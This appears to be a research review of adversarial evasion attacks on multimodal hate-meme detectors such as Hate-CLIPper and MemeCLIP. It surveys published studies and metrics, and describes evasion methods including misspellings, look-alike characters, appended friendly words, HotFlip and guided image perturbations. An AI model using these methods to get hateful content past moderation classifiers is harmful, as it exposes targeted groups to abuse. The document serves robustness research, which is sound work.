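In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the individual units, or neurons, in CLIP's image encoder and provided the classic evidence that written words affect it. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, one neuron responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the character Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers used this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten words in photographs could also often fool CLIP. The researchers called these tricks typographic attacks.

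Those neurons were in a convolutional version of CLIP. Hate-CLIPper uses a vision transformer, which divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 square patches. Components called attention heads then pass information between the patches and a class token, a running summary that CLIP uses to compute the image's embedding.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) located where in the network the class token, which summarizes the image, picks up written words. They printed the name of a wrong category on photographs of objects from 100 categories. Then they trained simple classifiers on the class token at every layer, some to identify the object and others to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the classifiers picked the right word more than 99% of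 the time in every CLIP model tested. However, they chose from only 100 words, which is much easier than reading an arbitrary caption.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) located the attention heads that read words in CLIP's image encoder. These heads, at most 10.1% of the total in any model, accounted for much of the effect of misleading words on object recognition. On one set of photographs with misleading words, five CLIP models identified the object 45.6% of the time on average. When the researchers stopped the word-reading heads from drawing on the image patches, this rose to 82.4%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only one percentage point. CLIP's image encoder therefore processes written words and objects partly separately. In a meme detector, the same heads carry evidence from the caption.

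The heads may be less sensitive to spelling than the tokenizer is. Liu and colleagues found features in them that respond to similar-looking text in otherwise unrelated images. One responded to both "Tamron" and "Tabor". If these features respond to the overall shape of a word, a misspelling that keeps most of the shape might not change their response much.

An experiment on two language models supports this idea, though only indirectly. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compares BERT, which receives text as tokens, with PIXEL, which receives it as an image. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT's input became almost 30% longer because words broke into more tokens, while PIXEL's hardly changed in length. BERT lost 20.4% of its original accuracy on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, and PIXEL lost 3.5%. But PIXEL was built to process pictures of plain text, while CLIP has to pick words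 out of a photograph, so CLIP may be less robust.

Image size also limits how much text CLIP's image encoder can recognize. Shrinking a meme from 1,120 pixels wide to 224 reduces letters 40 pixels high to 8 pixels, less than the height of a single patch. OCR software can work on the full-size image and may extract a caption that the encoder can't recognize.

Kumar and Nandakumar tried removing the printed words from Hate-CLIPper's training images. They found the caption with a text detector, then either covered it with a plain block or filled in the area to match its surroundings. They report, without figures, that the results were the same or slightly worse. Hate-CLIPper therefore probably gains little from the printed words when it also has an accurate typed copy. The printed words might matter more if the typed copy were damaged, but Kumar and Nandakumar didn't test that.

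### What makes an edit evasive

An edit is evasive if the detector catches the original meme and misses the edited one, and people still understand the same hateful message. If $m$ is the original, $m'$ is the edited version, $s$ is the detector's score and $\theta$ is its threshold, the detector's part of this definition is

$$s(m) > \theta \ge s(m')$$

The formula can't show whether people still understand the meme, so researchers need to ask them, especially when an edit replaces whole words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 56.5% of word-replacement attacks changed the sentence's meaning. They studied changes to single characters instead, and in some tests they ruled out any change that created a new English word.

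The definition covers only changes someone makes to a meme to get it past a detector that is already trained. It excludes backdoor attacks, which tamper with the detector's training.

These are the main families of edit, with harmless examples:

| Edit | Example | Effect on the extracted text | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "smell" becomes "smel" | Different tokens, unless OCR corrects the word | Slightly different word shape |
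| Look-alike characters | "hello" becomes "h3llo" or ends in a Cyrillic "о" | Different tokens | Small change for the digit, almost none for the Cyrillic letter |
| Paraphrase | "you smell lovely today" replaces "love the way you smell today" | Ordinary tokens, possibly a very different embedding | Different words |
| Coded wording | Members of a club write "bananas" when they mean rain | Ordinary tokens with a misleading meaning | Ordinary words with a misleading meaning |
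| Added friendly words | "have a great day" follows the original caption | Original tokens plus new ones that shift the embedding | Original words plus more text |
| Reduced legibility | Pale letters appear on a pale sky | Wrong or missing words from OCR | Fainter letters |

Better OCR would help with the last family and with some misspellings, but not with paraphrases or coded wording. Both encoders may recognize a code word and still represent the wrong meaning. An annotator who doesn't know what "bananas" means to members of the club might also judge the meme harmless, so a fair test needs annotators who know the code.

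Adding friendly words to a meme doesn't always lower a detector's hatefulness score. The tumbleweed meme's joke is cruel because its wording is kind, so a detector that has learned this might give the meme a higher score if someone added more kind words. The same words might lower the score of a meme with a different picture.

### Editing the string or the image

Many of these edits are easy to test by changing the typed caption in a dataset but not the image. These string-only tests isolate what happens in the text encoder. They can underestimate the effect of an edit rendered in the image, since the unchanged image may help the detector compensate. They can also overestimate it. If someone draws a Cyrillic "о" in an English caption, OCR software set to English will probably output a Latin "o", which removes the edit. A string-only test would keep the Cyrillic letter and might count an evasion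 that couldn't happen this way on a platform. The letter is more of a problem where the detector receives typed characters directly, such as from the text of a post.

To test a rendered edit properly, researchers have to redraw the caption, run OCR on the result, and give the detector both the new image and the OCR text. If they keep the old typed copy of the caption, they test only how the edit affects the image encoder. They also need a control image with the original wording redrawn in the same style as the edited caption, because a new font or position can change the score by itself.

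### What an attacker might know

An edit's effect also depends on how the attacker chose it. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can only guess or copy disguises that other people use.

An attacker who can submit memes and see the verdicts can keep trying until one passes. If each variant of a meme had an independent 8% chance of passing, someone who tried ten variants would succeed at least once 57% of the time, since $1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57$. Real variants tend to pass or fail together, so the true figure would be lower, but repeated attempts still help. Seeing the detector's score helps more than seeing only its verdict, because an attacker can tell from the score whether a failed edit came close. On a social network, the only feedback may be whether the post stays up.

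Anyone can download CLIP, and Hate-CLIPper leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so an attacker could also compute exactly how an edit moves the caption's CLIP embedding without using the detector. They still wouldn't know how the detector's score would change, because that depends on the layers trained on top of CLIP.

Even so, attacks that use only CLIP can affect a larger system. Abad Rocamora and colleagues demonstrated this on SDXL, an image generator that uses two CLIP text encoders. They searched for changes of up to two characters that moved the embeddings as far as possible, without using the rest of the generator. For two of the five sample captions they show, SDXL produced completely different images. Because a hate detector outputs a verdict instead of an image, this shows only that such attacks can carry over to another system, not how often they would work on memes.

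The best-informed attacker has the whole detector, including the trained classifier, and can calculate which changes lower the score most. Researchers use this setting to estimate the worst case. Withstanding random typos is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding edits chosen this way.

### Why accuracy doesn't measure evasion

Papers often report how far a detector's accuracy falls after an edit. This can make the problem look smaller than it is. In an illustrative test with 500 hateful and 500 benign memes, researchers edit every caption in the same way and keep the threshold fixed:

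| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes caught | 370 | 340 |
| Benign memes passed | 373 | 381 |
| Total correct | 743 | 721 |
| Accuracy | 74.3% | 72.1% |

Accuracy falls by only 2.2 percentage points, partly because the detector correctly passes eight more benign memes while catching 30 fewer hateful ones. That gain is unlikely on a platform, because people who post benign memes have little reason to disguise their captions. The drop also looks small because accuracy is calculated over all 1,000 memes, including the 130 hateful ones that the detector was already missing.

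The evasion rate counts only the memes that the detector originally caught:

$$\text{evasion rate} = \frac{\text{hateful memes caught before the edit but missed after it}}{\text{hateful memes caught before the edit}}$$

The net loss is 30 out of 370, or 8.1%. The evasion rate is at least this high, and it is higher if the edit also makes the detector catch memes it used to miss. If it newly catches 15, it must have lost 45 of the original 370, and the evasion rate is 12.2%. At most, it newly catches all 130 and loses 160, which gives 43.2%. To find the actual rate, researchers need the detector's result for each meme before and after the edit.

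An edit can evade the detector without changing its AUROC. If the edit lowers every meme's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and so does the AUROC. But hateful memes that were just above the threshold now fall below it, so the detector misses them.

Researchers also have to exclude memes that people can no longer understand after the edit. Suppose the detector stopped flagging 45 memes once they were edited, but ten of those no longer made sense to people. If all the other edited memes were still clear, the evasion rate would be 35 out of 360, or 9.7%.

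## What did the first attacks on meme detectors find?

Researchers began attacking meme detectors in 2020, the year the Hateful Memes dataset came out. One early study compared attackers who knew different amounts about the detector, and another tried only edits that anyone could make. Neither tested a CLIP-based detector, so their figures don't directly apply to systems like Hate-CLIPper.

### The "love" attack on text-only detectors

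One of the edits came from earlier work on plain text. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) attacked seven hate speech detectors for tweets and Wikipedia comments, five of which worked with whole words and two with short sequences of characters. The most effective attack deleted every space in a hateful message and added the word "love". A person can still read the result with some effort, but a word-based detector treats the run-together message as a single unknown word and recognizes only "love".

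The word-based detectors had F1 scores between 0.36 and 0.79 before the attack and 0.01 or less after it. The character-based detectors' scores fell less, from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55, because removing spaces leaves most short letter sequences intact. CLIP would also be less affected than a word-based detector, because its tokenizer never treats a whole message as unknown.

Adding friendly words also weakened the detectors when the spaces were left in, but it took more words. When Gröndahl and colleagues added 10 to 50 common words to each hateful message, the character-based detectors' F1 scores on hateful messages fell from 0.75 to about 0.5. They point out that, unlike most text classification, hate speech detection is asymmetric: adding hateful words to a harmless message makes it hateful, but adding harmless words to a hateful message doesn't necessarily make it harmless. A classifier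 that simply weighs the evidence for each class doesn't account for this asymmetry.

Training on edited messages helped against predictable edits. One word-based detector's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.09 when digits replaced letters, and training on messages with the same replacements raised it to 0.77. Training on messages without spaces barely helped word-based detectors, because each run-together message was a new unknown word.

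### Attackers with different amounts of knowledge

Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, attacked six of the baseline detectors for the Hateful Memes dataset:

| Detector | Image features | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | Grid | Late (average) |
| Concat BERT | Grid | Intermediate (concatenation) |
| MMBT Grid | Grid | Early |
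| MMBT Region | Region | Early |
| Visual BERT | Region | Early |
| Visual BERT with extra training on images and text | Region | Early |

Grid features come from an ordinary image network that the developers retrain with the rest of the detector, while region features come from a public object detector that they leave unchanged.

The team measured the share of originally correct verdicts that an attack turned into wrong ones. If $C$ is the set of memes that the detector classifies correctly before the attack and $C'$ is the set that it classifies correctly afterwards, this flip rate is

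$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{|C \setminus C'|}{|C|}$$

The top line counts the memes that are in $C$ but not in $C'$.

Unlike the evasion rate, the flip rate also counts benign memes that the detector wrongly flags after the edit, which can hide a serious failure. For example, a detector that catches 180 of 500 hateful memes and passes 420 of 500 benign ones is 60% accurate. If an edit made it pass everything, it would miss all 180 hateful memes that it used to catch, so the evasion rate would be 100%. The flip rate would be only 30%, or 180 of the 600 memes that it originally classified correctly.

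For the text attacks, Evtimov and colleagues altered characters in the typed caption and left the image alone, so these were string-only edits. The changes included typos, split words, emojis, decorative letters and random replacement characters. Some edits were random. Others came from a guided search, which worked like this:

1. Make many copies of the caption, each with one small random change.
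2. Discard any copy that has drifted too far from the original spelling.
3. Run the rest through a detector and see how far each one lowers its confidence in the correct verdict.
4. Stop if the verdict flips. Otherwise keep the most damaging copies and repeat.

An attacker with full access to the target detector ran this search on it directly. An attacker with only the training data ran the search on a similar detector and hoped the result would also work on the target.

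The image attacks kept the typed caption and changed the pixels slightly. Most used projected gradient descent, which repeats the step

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\left(x_i - \alpha \nabla_{x_i} L\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $L$ is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} L$ shows which way to move each pixel, and Proj pulls back any pixel that has moved more than a fixed limit from its original value.

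One version of the attack needed only the public object detector. It changed a hateful meme's picture until the features the detector extracted from it resembled those of the benign confounder with the same caption. The skunk meme's picture, for example, would still look like a skunk to people, but its features would resemble those of a picture of roses.

| What the attacker changed | What the attacker had | Correct verdicts flipped |
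|---|---|---|
| Caption, light random edits | Nothing | 9–15% |
| Caption, guided edits | Training data | 16–19% |
| Caption, guided edits | The detector | 25–30% |
| Caption, heavy random edits | Nothing | 25–30% |
| Image, random noise | Nothing | 5–8% |
| Image, guided changes | Public image classifiers | 12–17% |
| Image, guided changes | Training data (grid models) | 44% |
| Image, guided changes | The object detector (region models) | 45% |
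| Image, guided changes | The detector (grid models) | 98% |
| Caption and image | Training data | Up to 73% |

The heavy random edits made the captions unreadable, so they don't count as evasion, but they show how much worse the detectors perform when the caption is gibberish. A guided search that changed only a few characters reduced performance about as much. The team assumed that people could still understand those captions because the search limited the number of changes.

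Evtimov and colleagues conclude that image attacks are stronger than text attacks, even though the detectors depend heavily on text. This holds for attackers with some knowledge of the system. An image has many thousands of pixel values that can each shift slightly, while a caption has a few dozen characters and every change is visible, so a guided attack has far more ways to alter the image. For attackers with no knowledge of the system, text attacks were stronger. Light random edits to the caption flipped more verdicts than random noise in the image. Later studies also disagree about whether the image or the text matters more.

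The 98% applies only to the models with grid features. On the models with region features, attackers with full access flipped 24%, less than the 45% for attackers who had only the object detector. More knowledge can't really make an attacker weaker, but the gradient can't pass through the step in which the object detector chooses its regions. The team therefore used a workaround, and they treat the 24% as a lower bound.

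These detectors were also weak. Their accuracy in this study was between 58.8% and 63.2%, on a test set where guessing gets 50%. The version of Visual BERT that scored 69.5% in Kiela and colleagues' tests scored only 59.3% here. Many of the correct verdicts may have been lucky or close to the decision threshold, and so easy to flip. A better detector might therefore have a lower flip rate under the same attack.

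### Did the type of fusion matter?

Evtimov and colleagues found that detectors with different kinds of fusion failed at similar rates when an attacker changed only the caption or only the image, but not when the attacker changed both. With access to the training data, an attacker who changed both flipped 73% of Concat BERT's correct classifications and 67% of MMBT Grid's, the two worst results among the detectors. The researchers suggest that intermediate and early fusion with grid features may be the most vulnerable to attacks on both caption and image.

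The choice of models makes this hard to confirm. All three models with region features use early fusion, so comparing late and early fusion can easily become a comparison of grid and region features. Only the three grid models differ mainly in fusion, and each uses a different type. The image results are also averages over the three models in each group, which would hide differences between them.

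Combined attacks on image and caption can be very effective even if fusion adds no vulnerability of its own. If a detector flags memes scoring above 0.5 and a hateful meme scores 0.8, a caption edit that lowers the score by 0.2 fails, and so does an image change that lowers it by 0.2. Together they lower it to 0.4, and the detector misses the meme. The flip rate for a combined attack can therefore be higher than the sum of the two separate rates, even though the effects on the score only add up. Concat BERT, which doesn't multiply image and text features, was the worst affected model.

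In *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021) attributed the detectors' vulnerability more directly to fusion. Their attack identifies the parts of the image and the words that most affect the fused features, then removes them until the classification changes. On 250 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, it succeeded 97% of the time against a late-fusion detector and 83% of the time against MMBT. An attack on the image alone succeeded 59% and 47% of the time, respectively, and an attack that replaced words in the caption never succeeded.

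Removing parts of a meme can change its meaning. If the attack deletes the word "smell" from the skunk meme, the insult may disappear, in which case a detector is right to pass the meme. Vishwamitra and colleagues give one example from the Hateful Memes dataset in which their attack needed to remove only words. Some of their successful attacks may therefore be closer to text confounders than to evasive edits.

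### Nine edits that need no expertise

In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues tested attacks that people could make with ordinary image software and no knowledge of the detector. All nine attacks edited the meme's image, as a person posting it would. Google's OCR service then extracted the caption from the edited image, and the detector received both. This setup is much closer to what happens on a platform than the 2020 tests, which edited only the caption string.

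Three of the nine edits targeted the caption. One added the word "LOVE" in tiny letters at a random place, one blurred the caption, and one scattered black and white dots over it (salt-and-pepper noise). Five edits distorted the whole image, with light or heavy salt-and-pepper noise, a newspaper-style dot pattern, or light or heavy "spread", which swaps pixels at random, making the picture look jittery. The last edit combined the added word with noise over the whole image.

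The detectors were UNITER and Visual BERT, which use early fusion, and a third that concatenates text features from RoBERTa with image features from ResNet. Before the edits, their macro-F1 was about 85 on MAMI, 74–79 on HarMeme and 61–64 on the Hateful Memes dataset. The table gives the range of losses across the three detectors, in points of macro-F1. A minus sign means the score improved.

| Edit | Hateful Memes | MAMI | HarMeme |
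|---|---|---|---|
| Added "LOVE" | −0.6 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −2.9 to −0.2 |
| Blurred caption | −1.4 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.1 to 10.0 |
| Noise on the caption | −1.6 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.2 | −2.8 to 3.9 |
| Light noise, whole image | 0.3 to 1.6 | 2.3 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 4.9 |
| Heavy noise, whole image | 2.0 to 3.9 | 4.4 to 5.5 | 8.3 to 16.6 |
| Newspaper dots | 0.5 to 3.8 | 6.8 to 14.5 | 4.6 to 7.9 |
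| Light spread | 0.5 to 2.3 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 11.5 to 16.6 |
| Heavy spread | 2.7 to 6.7 | 4.2 to 8.8 | 25.4 to 28.2 |
| Added "LOVE" and noise | 1.4 to 3.2 | 5.3 to 16.5 | 5.0 to 6.6 |

The abstract gives the largest drop as 10%, which fits the result for the blurred caption on HarMeme but not for the heavy spread. The largest drop was 28.2 points, when Visual BERT fell from 75.6 to 47.4. That is only about four points above the score of a detector that labeled every meme harmless.

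Adding a friendly word had little effect on the meme detectors, but this doesn't show that they can resist friendly words. The letters were only five pixels high, and Aggarwal and colleagues don't report whether the OCR software picked them up. They got the same results with "CARESS", as one would expect if neither word reached the text encoder. They also left the rest of the caption intact, whereas the attack on text-only detectors had first made the original message unrecognizable.

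The small changes in the table may be due to chance. HarMeme's test set has 354 memes, of which about 93 are hateful, so a few changed classifications can move macro-F1 by a point or two. Chance probably explains the apparent benefit of adding "LOVE" better than anything about the word does. The losses on the Hateful Memes dataset may look small because the detectors already scored so low before the attacks.

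Aggarwal and colleagues edited both hateful and benign memes and report only macro-F1, so some of the lost points may come from benign memes that the detectors began to flag. They intended the edits to leave the message clear, but they don't report asking people to read the edited memes, and heavy spread could make small captions hard to read.

### Why the image and text effects are hard to separate

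Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that image attacks are always more severe than text attacks, but an image attack can damage the extracted text as well as the image features. The OCR software works on the same image as the detector, so noise or spread applied to the whole picture also covers the letters.

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, had already shown that noise can stop Google's service from detecting text in an image. When they added salt-and-pepper noise to 35% of an image that contained text, the service found no text, though a person could still read it easily. After they filtered out the noise, the service extracted the text correctly. This result comes from a single image, and Google may well have improved the software before 2023.

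The loss of extracted text could explain much of the damage on HarMeme. The detector Breiteneder and colleagues tested on HarMeme's COVID-19 memes lost most of its F1 score without extracted text, even though the pictures were unchanged. In the 2020 study, which left the typed caption intact, random image noise flipped only 5–8% of correct classifications. The noise, datasets and measures differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

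A cleaner test would use four versions of each meme:

| | Text from the original image | Text from the distorted image |
|---|---|---|
| **Original image** | Normal score | Effect through the text |
| **Distorted image** | Effect through the image | Effect through both |

Aggarwal and colleagues report only the top left and bottom right cells. Even the top left is uncertain for the Hateful Memes dataset, because they describe its text as typed by annotators in one place and describe running OCR on the memes in another. If the original scores used typed captions and the edited ones used OCR, some of the loss would come from ordinary OCR errors. In *Rainbow Noise* (2025), Tong, Wei and colleagues later tested every combination of four caption attacks and three image distortions on PrideMM.

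### Countermeasures that sometimes made things worse

Aggarwal and colleagues tried two ways to make UNITER more robust. One was contrastive learning, for which they made an altered copy of each training meme, with changes such as blur or noise in the image and typos or look-alike characters in the text. An extra loss pulled the embeddings of a meme and its copy together and pushed other memes away. This directly trains the model to classify a disguised copy the same way as the original, a skill that the Hateful Memes dataset leaves out.

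For adversarial training, they used VILLA, which adds small disturbances to the text or image embeddings, one at a time, during training so that the detector learns to give the right answer despite them. They also averaged the probabilities from the two trained detectors.

These are the average changes in macro-F1 on edited memes, compared with UNITER without a countermeasure:

| Countermeasure | Hateful Memes | MAMI | HarMeme |
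|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | −0.1 | −7.8 | −1.4 |
| Adversarial training | +2.3 | −3.2 | +0.5 |
| Average of the two | +2.5 | −2.3 | +0.9 |

All three countermeasures lowered performance on MAMI. The largest loss, 16.1 points, came from using contrastive learning against the combination of an added word and noise. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the poor quality of MAMI's images caused these losses. On HarMeme, the best countermeasure still left UNITER about nine points below its score on unedited memes. None of the countermeasures helped against newspaper dots or the combined edit on any dataset. Performance also declined steadily once the team used more than five adversarial examples for each training meme.

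Even the improvement on the Hateful Memes dataset may not reflect greater robustness. Adding "LOVE" to those memes had lowered UNITER's score by only 0.1 points, yet the averaged detector scored 6.4 points higher on the edited memes. Since UNITER had lost so little, the averaged detector must have become better at classifying memes in general. Against newspaper dots, it scored slightly below the original UNITER. Its scores on these two edits therefore differed by about 10 points, compared with three for UNITER without countermeasures. By that measure, the averaged detector was more sensitive to the type of edit, even though its average score was higher.

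Vishwamitra and colleagues got similarly disappointing results from adversarial training. They added 247 memes from their own attack to the training set and retrained MMBT. The model learned to classify those memes almost perfectly, but it still misclassified new memes made by the same attack.

*They Said Memes Were Harmless-We Found the Ones That Hurt* (2026) reports better results for a more recent method, a system with added cultural knowledge. Under four kinds of edit, the system lost less than 4% of its macro-F1 on average, while ordinary vision-language models lost 11–15%. But one edit hid a fifth of the caption at random, and another replaced hate symbols with harmless icons. Both can remove the hateful message, in which case the detector's classification should change.

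## How much do caption edits degrade CLIP-based detectors?

The broadest published test, *Rainbow Noise*, found that editing only the caption reduced MemeCLIP's accuracy by 0 to 3.5 percentage points. Distorting the picture as well raised the loss to as much as 8 points. The test edited only the extracted text and left the original words visible in the image, so these losses don't show how often an edited meme would get past a detector on a real platform.

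### The Rainbow Noise test

Tong and colleagues tested two main detectors on PrideMM, the dataset of memes about the LGBTQ+ movement. MemeCLIP keeps CLIP's encoders frozen and multiplies the image and caption features together. MemeBLIP2, which Liu, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *MemeBlip2*, combines features in the same way but takes them from BLIP-2, a different vision-language model. On unedited memes, they report 77.5% accuracy for MemeBLIP2 and 74.4% for MemeCLIP, though MemeCLIP has the higher AUROC (83.4 against 81.8).

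*Rainbow Noise* also tests GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, for comparison, but not on the combination of caption edits and image distortions. Such comparisons are rough because a general-purpose model's score depends heavily on how researchers use it. Published accuracies on PrideMM for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, range from 58.0% in tests by Mei and colleagues to 67.7% in the MemeBLIP2 paper, where the model received only the captions.

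The test used four kinds of caption edit:

- Typos include both mistakes that people commonly make and errors added by a program.
- HotFlip uses a model's gradients to choose which characters to replace.
- Universal triggers are a fixed string of words or word fragments, found by a search, that pushes many different texts towards the wrong verdict.
- Back-translation sends the caption through a translation program into another language and back, which usually produces a paraphrase.

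HotFlip, in its original form, represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1. It can then estimate how much the model's loss $L$ would rise if character $a$ at position $i$ became character $b$:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

It makes the replacement with the highest estimate. An attacker needs access to a model's internals to calculate the estimates, but anyone can make typos or use a translation program.

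There were also three image distortions. A universal adversarial perturbation is one faint pattern of pixel changes designed to mislead a classifier on many images. Common corruptions include blur, noise and heavy compression. AugMix blends several ordinary image adjustments and was designed for training more robust classifiers, not for attacking them. Pairing each of the four caption edits with each distortion makes twelve pairs.

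### MemeCLIP's losses

MemeCLIP got 74.3% of unedited memes right. The table gives its accuracy after each caption edit, alone and with each image distortion:

| Caption edit | Original image | Universal perturbation | Common corruptions | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 72.1% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| HotFlip | 70.8% | 72.6% | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| Universal triggers | 72.5% | 73.8% | 71.8% | 73.4% |
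| Back-translation | 74.3% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 68.9% |

A loss of two or three points matters because CLIP-based detectors differ so little on this dataset. The five that Mei and colleagues list all score between 72.2% and 76.3% on unedited memes. Plain CLIP features with a trained classifier get 72.4%, so typos alone are enough to cancel MemeCLIP's advantage over that much simpler detector. A detector that labeled every meme as not hateful would get 51%. HotFlip removes about 15% of MemeCLIP's gain over that baseline, and the worst pair removes about a third.

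Back-translation alone doesn't change the detector's accuracy, but combined with image distortions it is the most damaging of the four edits. One possible explanation is that the clean image still shows the original wording, which helps the detector when the extracted text is a paraphrase, and that distorting the image removes this help. If so, distortions should also make typos and HotFlip much more damaging, but they don't. Tong and colleagues don't resolve this discrepancy.

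In five of the nine other pairs, also distorting the image improved accuracy compared with the caption edit alone. The universal perturbation raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.8 points. It's hard to see why an attack would help, so differences of this size may be noise, including the 1.8-point loss from universal triggers.

### Could the losses be chance?

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ memes is

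$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Tong and colleagues report a test set of 1,003 memes. At that size, an accuracy of 74.3% would have a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points either way.

The real test set was probably half that size. PrideMM has 5,063 memes, and Shah and colleagues set aside 10% of them for testing, which is about 507. The printed accuracies also support this number. Only about half of all three-decimal accuracies are possible with 507 memes, yet 34 of the 36 results for pairs of edits match a whole number of correct verdicts. For a test set of this size, the standard error is 1.9 points and the margin of error is 3.8, which is more than the loss from any caption edit alone.

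That margin is too pessimistic for a before-and-after comparison, however, because the detector classified the same memes both times. What matters is how many verdicts changed. If $b$ verdicts went from right to wrong and $c$ went from wrong to right, the net loss is $b - c$, and chance is an unlikely explanation when

$$b - c > 1.96\sqrt{b + c}$$

On 507 memes, typos reduced MemeCLIP's correct verdicts by about 11. Chance is a very unlikely explanation if 11 verdicts became wrong and none became right, but a plausible one if 31 became wrong and 20 became right. HotFlip's net loss of about 18 is stronger evidence of a real effect, because chance is an unlikely explanation unless more than 84 verdicts changed. The worst of the twelve results was a net loss of about 40, which is too large to be chance under almost any assumption but overstates the typical loss because it was selected as the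 worst.

Tong and colleagues report only totals, so $b$, $c$ and the evasion rate can't be calculated. Suppose MemeCLIP originally caught 185 of the roughly 250 hateful memes in the test set. If HotFlip's net loss of 18 correct verdicts fell entirely on hateful memes, the detector would catch about 10% fewer of them. If HotFlip also led the detector to pass some benign memes it had previously flagged, the loss among hateful memes would be larger. A 3.5-point fall in accuracy could therefore be consistent with an evasion rate well above 10%, or with one below 10% if many of the new errors were on benign memes.

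The detector's setup matters about as much as the edits. Shah and colleagues' results varied by only about 0.2 points between training runs, but their 76.1% with MemeCLIP on unedited memes was 1.8 points higher than Tong and colleagues' result.

### What the captions and images showed

Tong and colleagues edited only the caption strings. They write that the images "remain clean", so the image encoder still received the original words. They promise to release the code, which would show exactly how they made the edits, but don't say where.

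Memes like the ones in this test wouldn't occur on a platform that uses OCR. This difference is especially important for HotFlip, since Tong and colleagues' example of a HotFlip caption is barely readable. In their test, a person would still understand the meme because the image contains the original caption. If someone posted it with the garbled caption instead, viewers might not understand it, so the edit might not count as evasive.

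An attacker can also use a model to help choose much smaller edits. One two-character edit by Abad Rocamora and colleagues makes a description of a child on some stairs begin "A ch:ld in a pink dr_ss", which anyone can read. An attack limited to such changes would be better evidence about evasion than HotFlip is here, even if it reduced the detector's accuracy less.

PrideMM also differs from real use because Shah and colleagues deleted symbols and non-English characters after extracting the captions with OCR. If a platform did the same, it would delete the colon and the underscore from the example above. It would also turn a "hello" disguised with a final Cyrillic "о" into "hell". Cleaning can therefore change one disguise into another without restoring the original word, so researchers need to clean captions after editing them to get realistic results.

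### Captions without the picture

One part of *Rainbow Noise* does prevent the original words from helping. Tong and colleagues ran both detectors again with the caption features alone, leaving the image features out of the fusion step:

| Caption | MemeCLIP | MemeBLIP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.9% | 56.0% |
| Typos | 50.1% | 46.0% |
| HotFlip | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| Universal triggers | 57.0% | 53.0% |
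| Back-translation | 54.8% | 52.0% |

Without the image, typos lower MemeCLIP's score by 8.8 points, four times the drop with the image. After typos or HotFlip edits, MemeCLIP does no better than a detector that labels every meme as not hateful, and MemeBLIP2 does worse.

With the image features alone, MemeCLIP scored 48.5% on unedited memes and slightly more, up to 50.9%, after the image distortions. MemeBLIP2 scored 46.0% on unedited memes and at most 48.0% on distorted ones. These scores are at or below chance, so they can't show whether the distortions hurt performance. They are also far below the 70.0% that Shah and colleagues got from a classifier trained on CLIP's image features, which suggests that MemeCLIP fails here because its classifier never learned to work with only one input.

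### Misleading robustness scores

*Rainbow Noise* also reports two robustness scores. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on clean memes and $A_p$ is the accuracy after an edit, they are

$$\gamma^a = 1 - \frac{A_c - A_p}{100}, \qquad \gamma^r = 1 - \frac{A_c - A_p}{A_c}$$

The first score, absolute robustness, works only if the accuracies are entered as percentages. Tong and colleagues entered fractions, so every loss shrinks by a factor of 100. When HotFlip lowers MemeCLIP's caption-only accuracy from 0.589 to 0.514, the score is 0.99925, though it should be 0.925. Even a detector that fell from perfect accuracy to zero would get 0.99. The second score, relative robustness, doesn't have this problem. For the same edit it is 0.873, meaning MemeCLIP kept about 87% of its original accuracy.

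The F1 scores are doubtful too. With two classes, macro-F1 calculated as the average of the two F1 scores cannot exceed accuracy. Yet after typos and the universal perturbation, MemeBLIP2 has an accuracy of 0.680 and a reported macro-F1 of 0.702. The study may have averaged precision and recall across the classes before calculating F1, or calculated F1 for hateful memes only. Accuracy and AUROC are safer to compare.

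### MemeBLIP2 and the Text Denoising Adapter

To make MemeBLIP2 more robust, Tong and colleagues added a Text Denoising Adapter, a small module that adjusts the caption's embedding when the text is unreliable. Let $D$ be the adapter, $v$ the picture's vector and $t$ the caption's vector. Leaving out normalization, MemeBLIP2 then multiplies the picture's features by the adjusted caption features:

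$$f = v \odot D(t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in one vector is multiplied by the number in the same position in the other. If an edit moves the caption's vector by $\Delta t$, the combined features change by

$$\Delta f = v \odot \left[D(t + \Delta t) - D(t)\right]$$

The adapter should make the part in brackets as small as possible for a typo but leave it large for a text confounder, because the detector's prediction should change in that case. An adapter that shrinks it in both cases will make the detector less sensitive to caption edits but also less accurate on clean memes.

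These are the accuracies of MemeBLIP2 after each pair of edits, first without the adapter and then with it:

| Caption edit | Universal perturbation | Common corruptions | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
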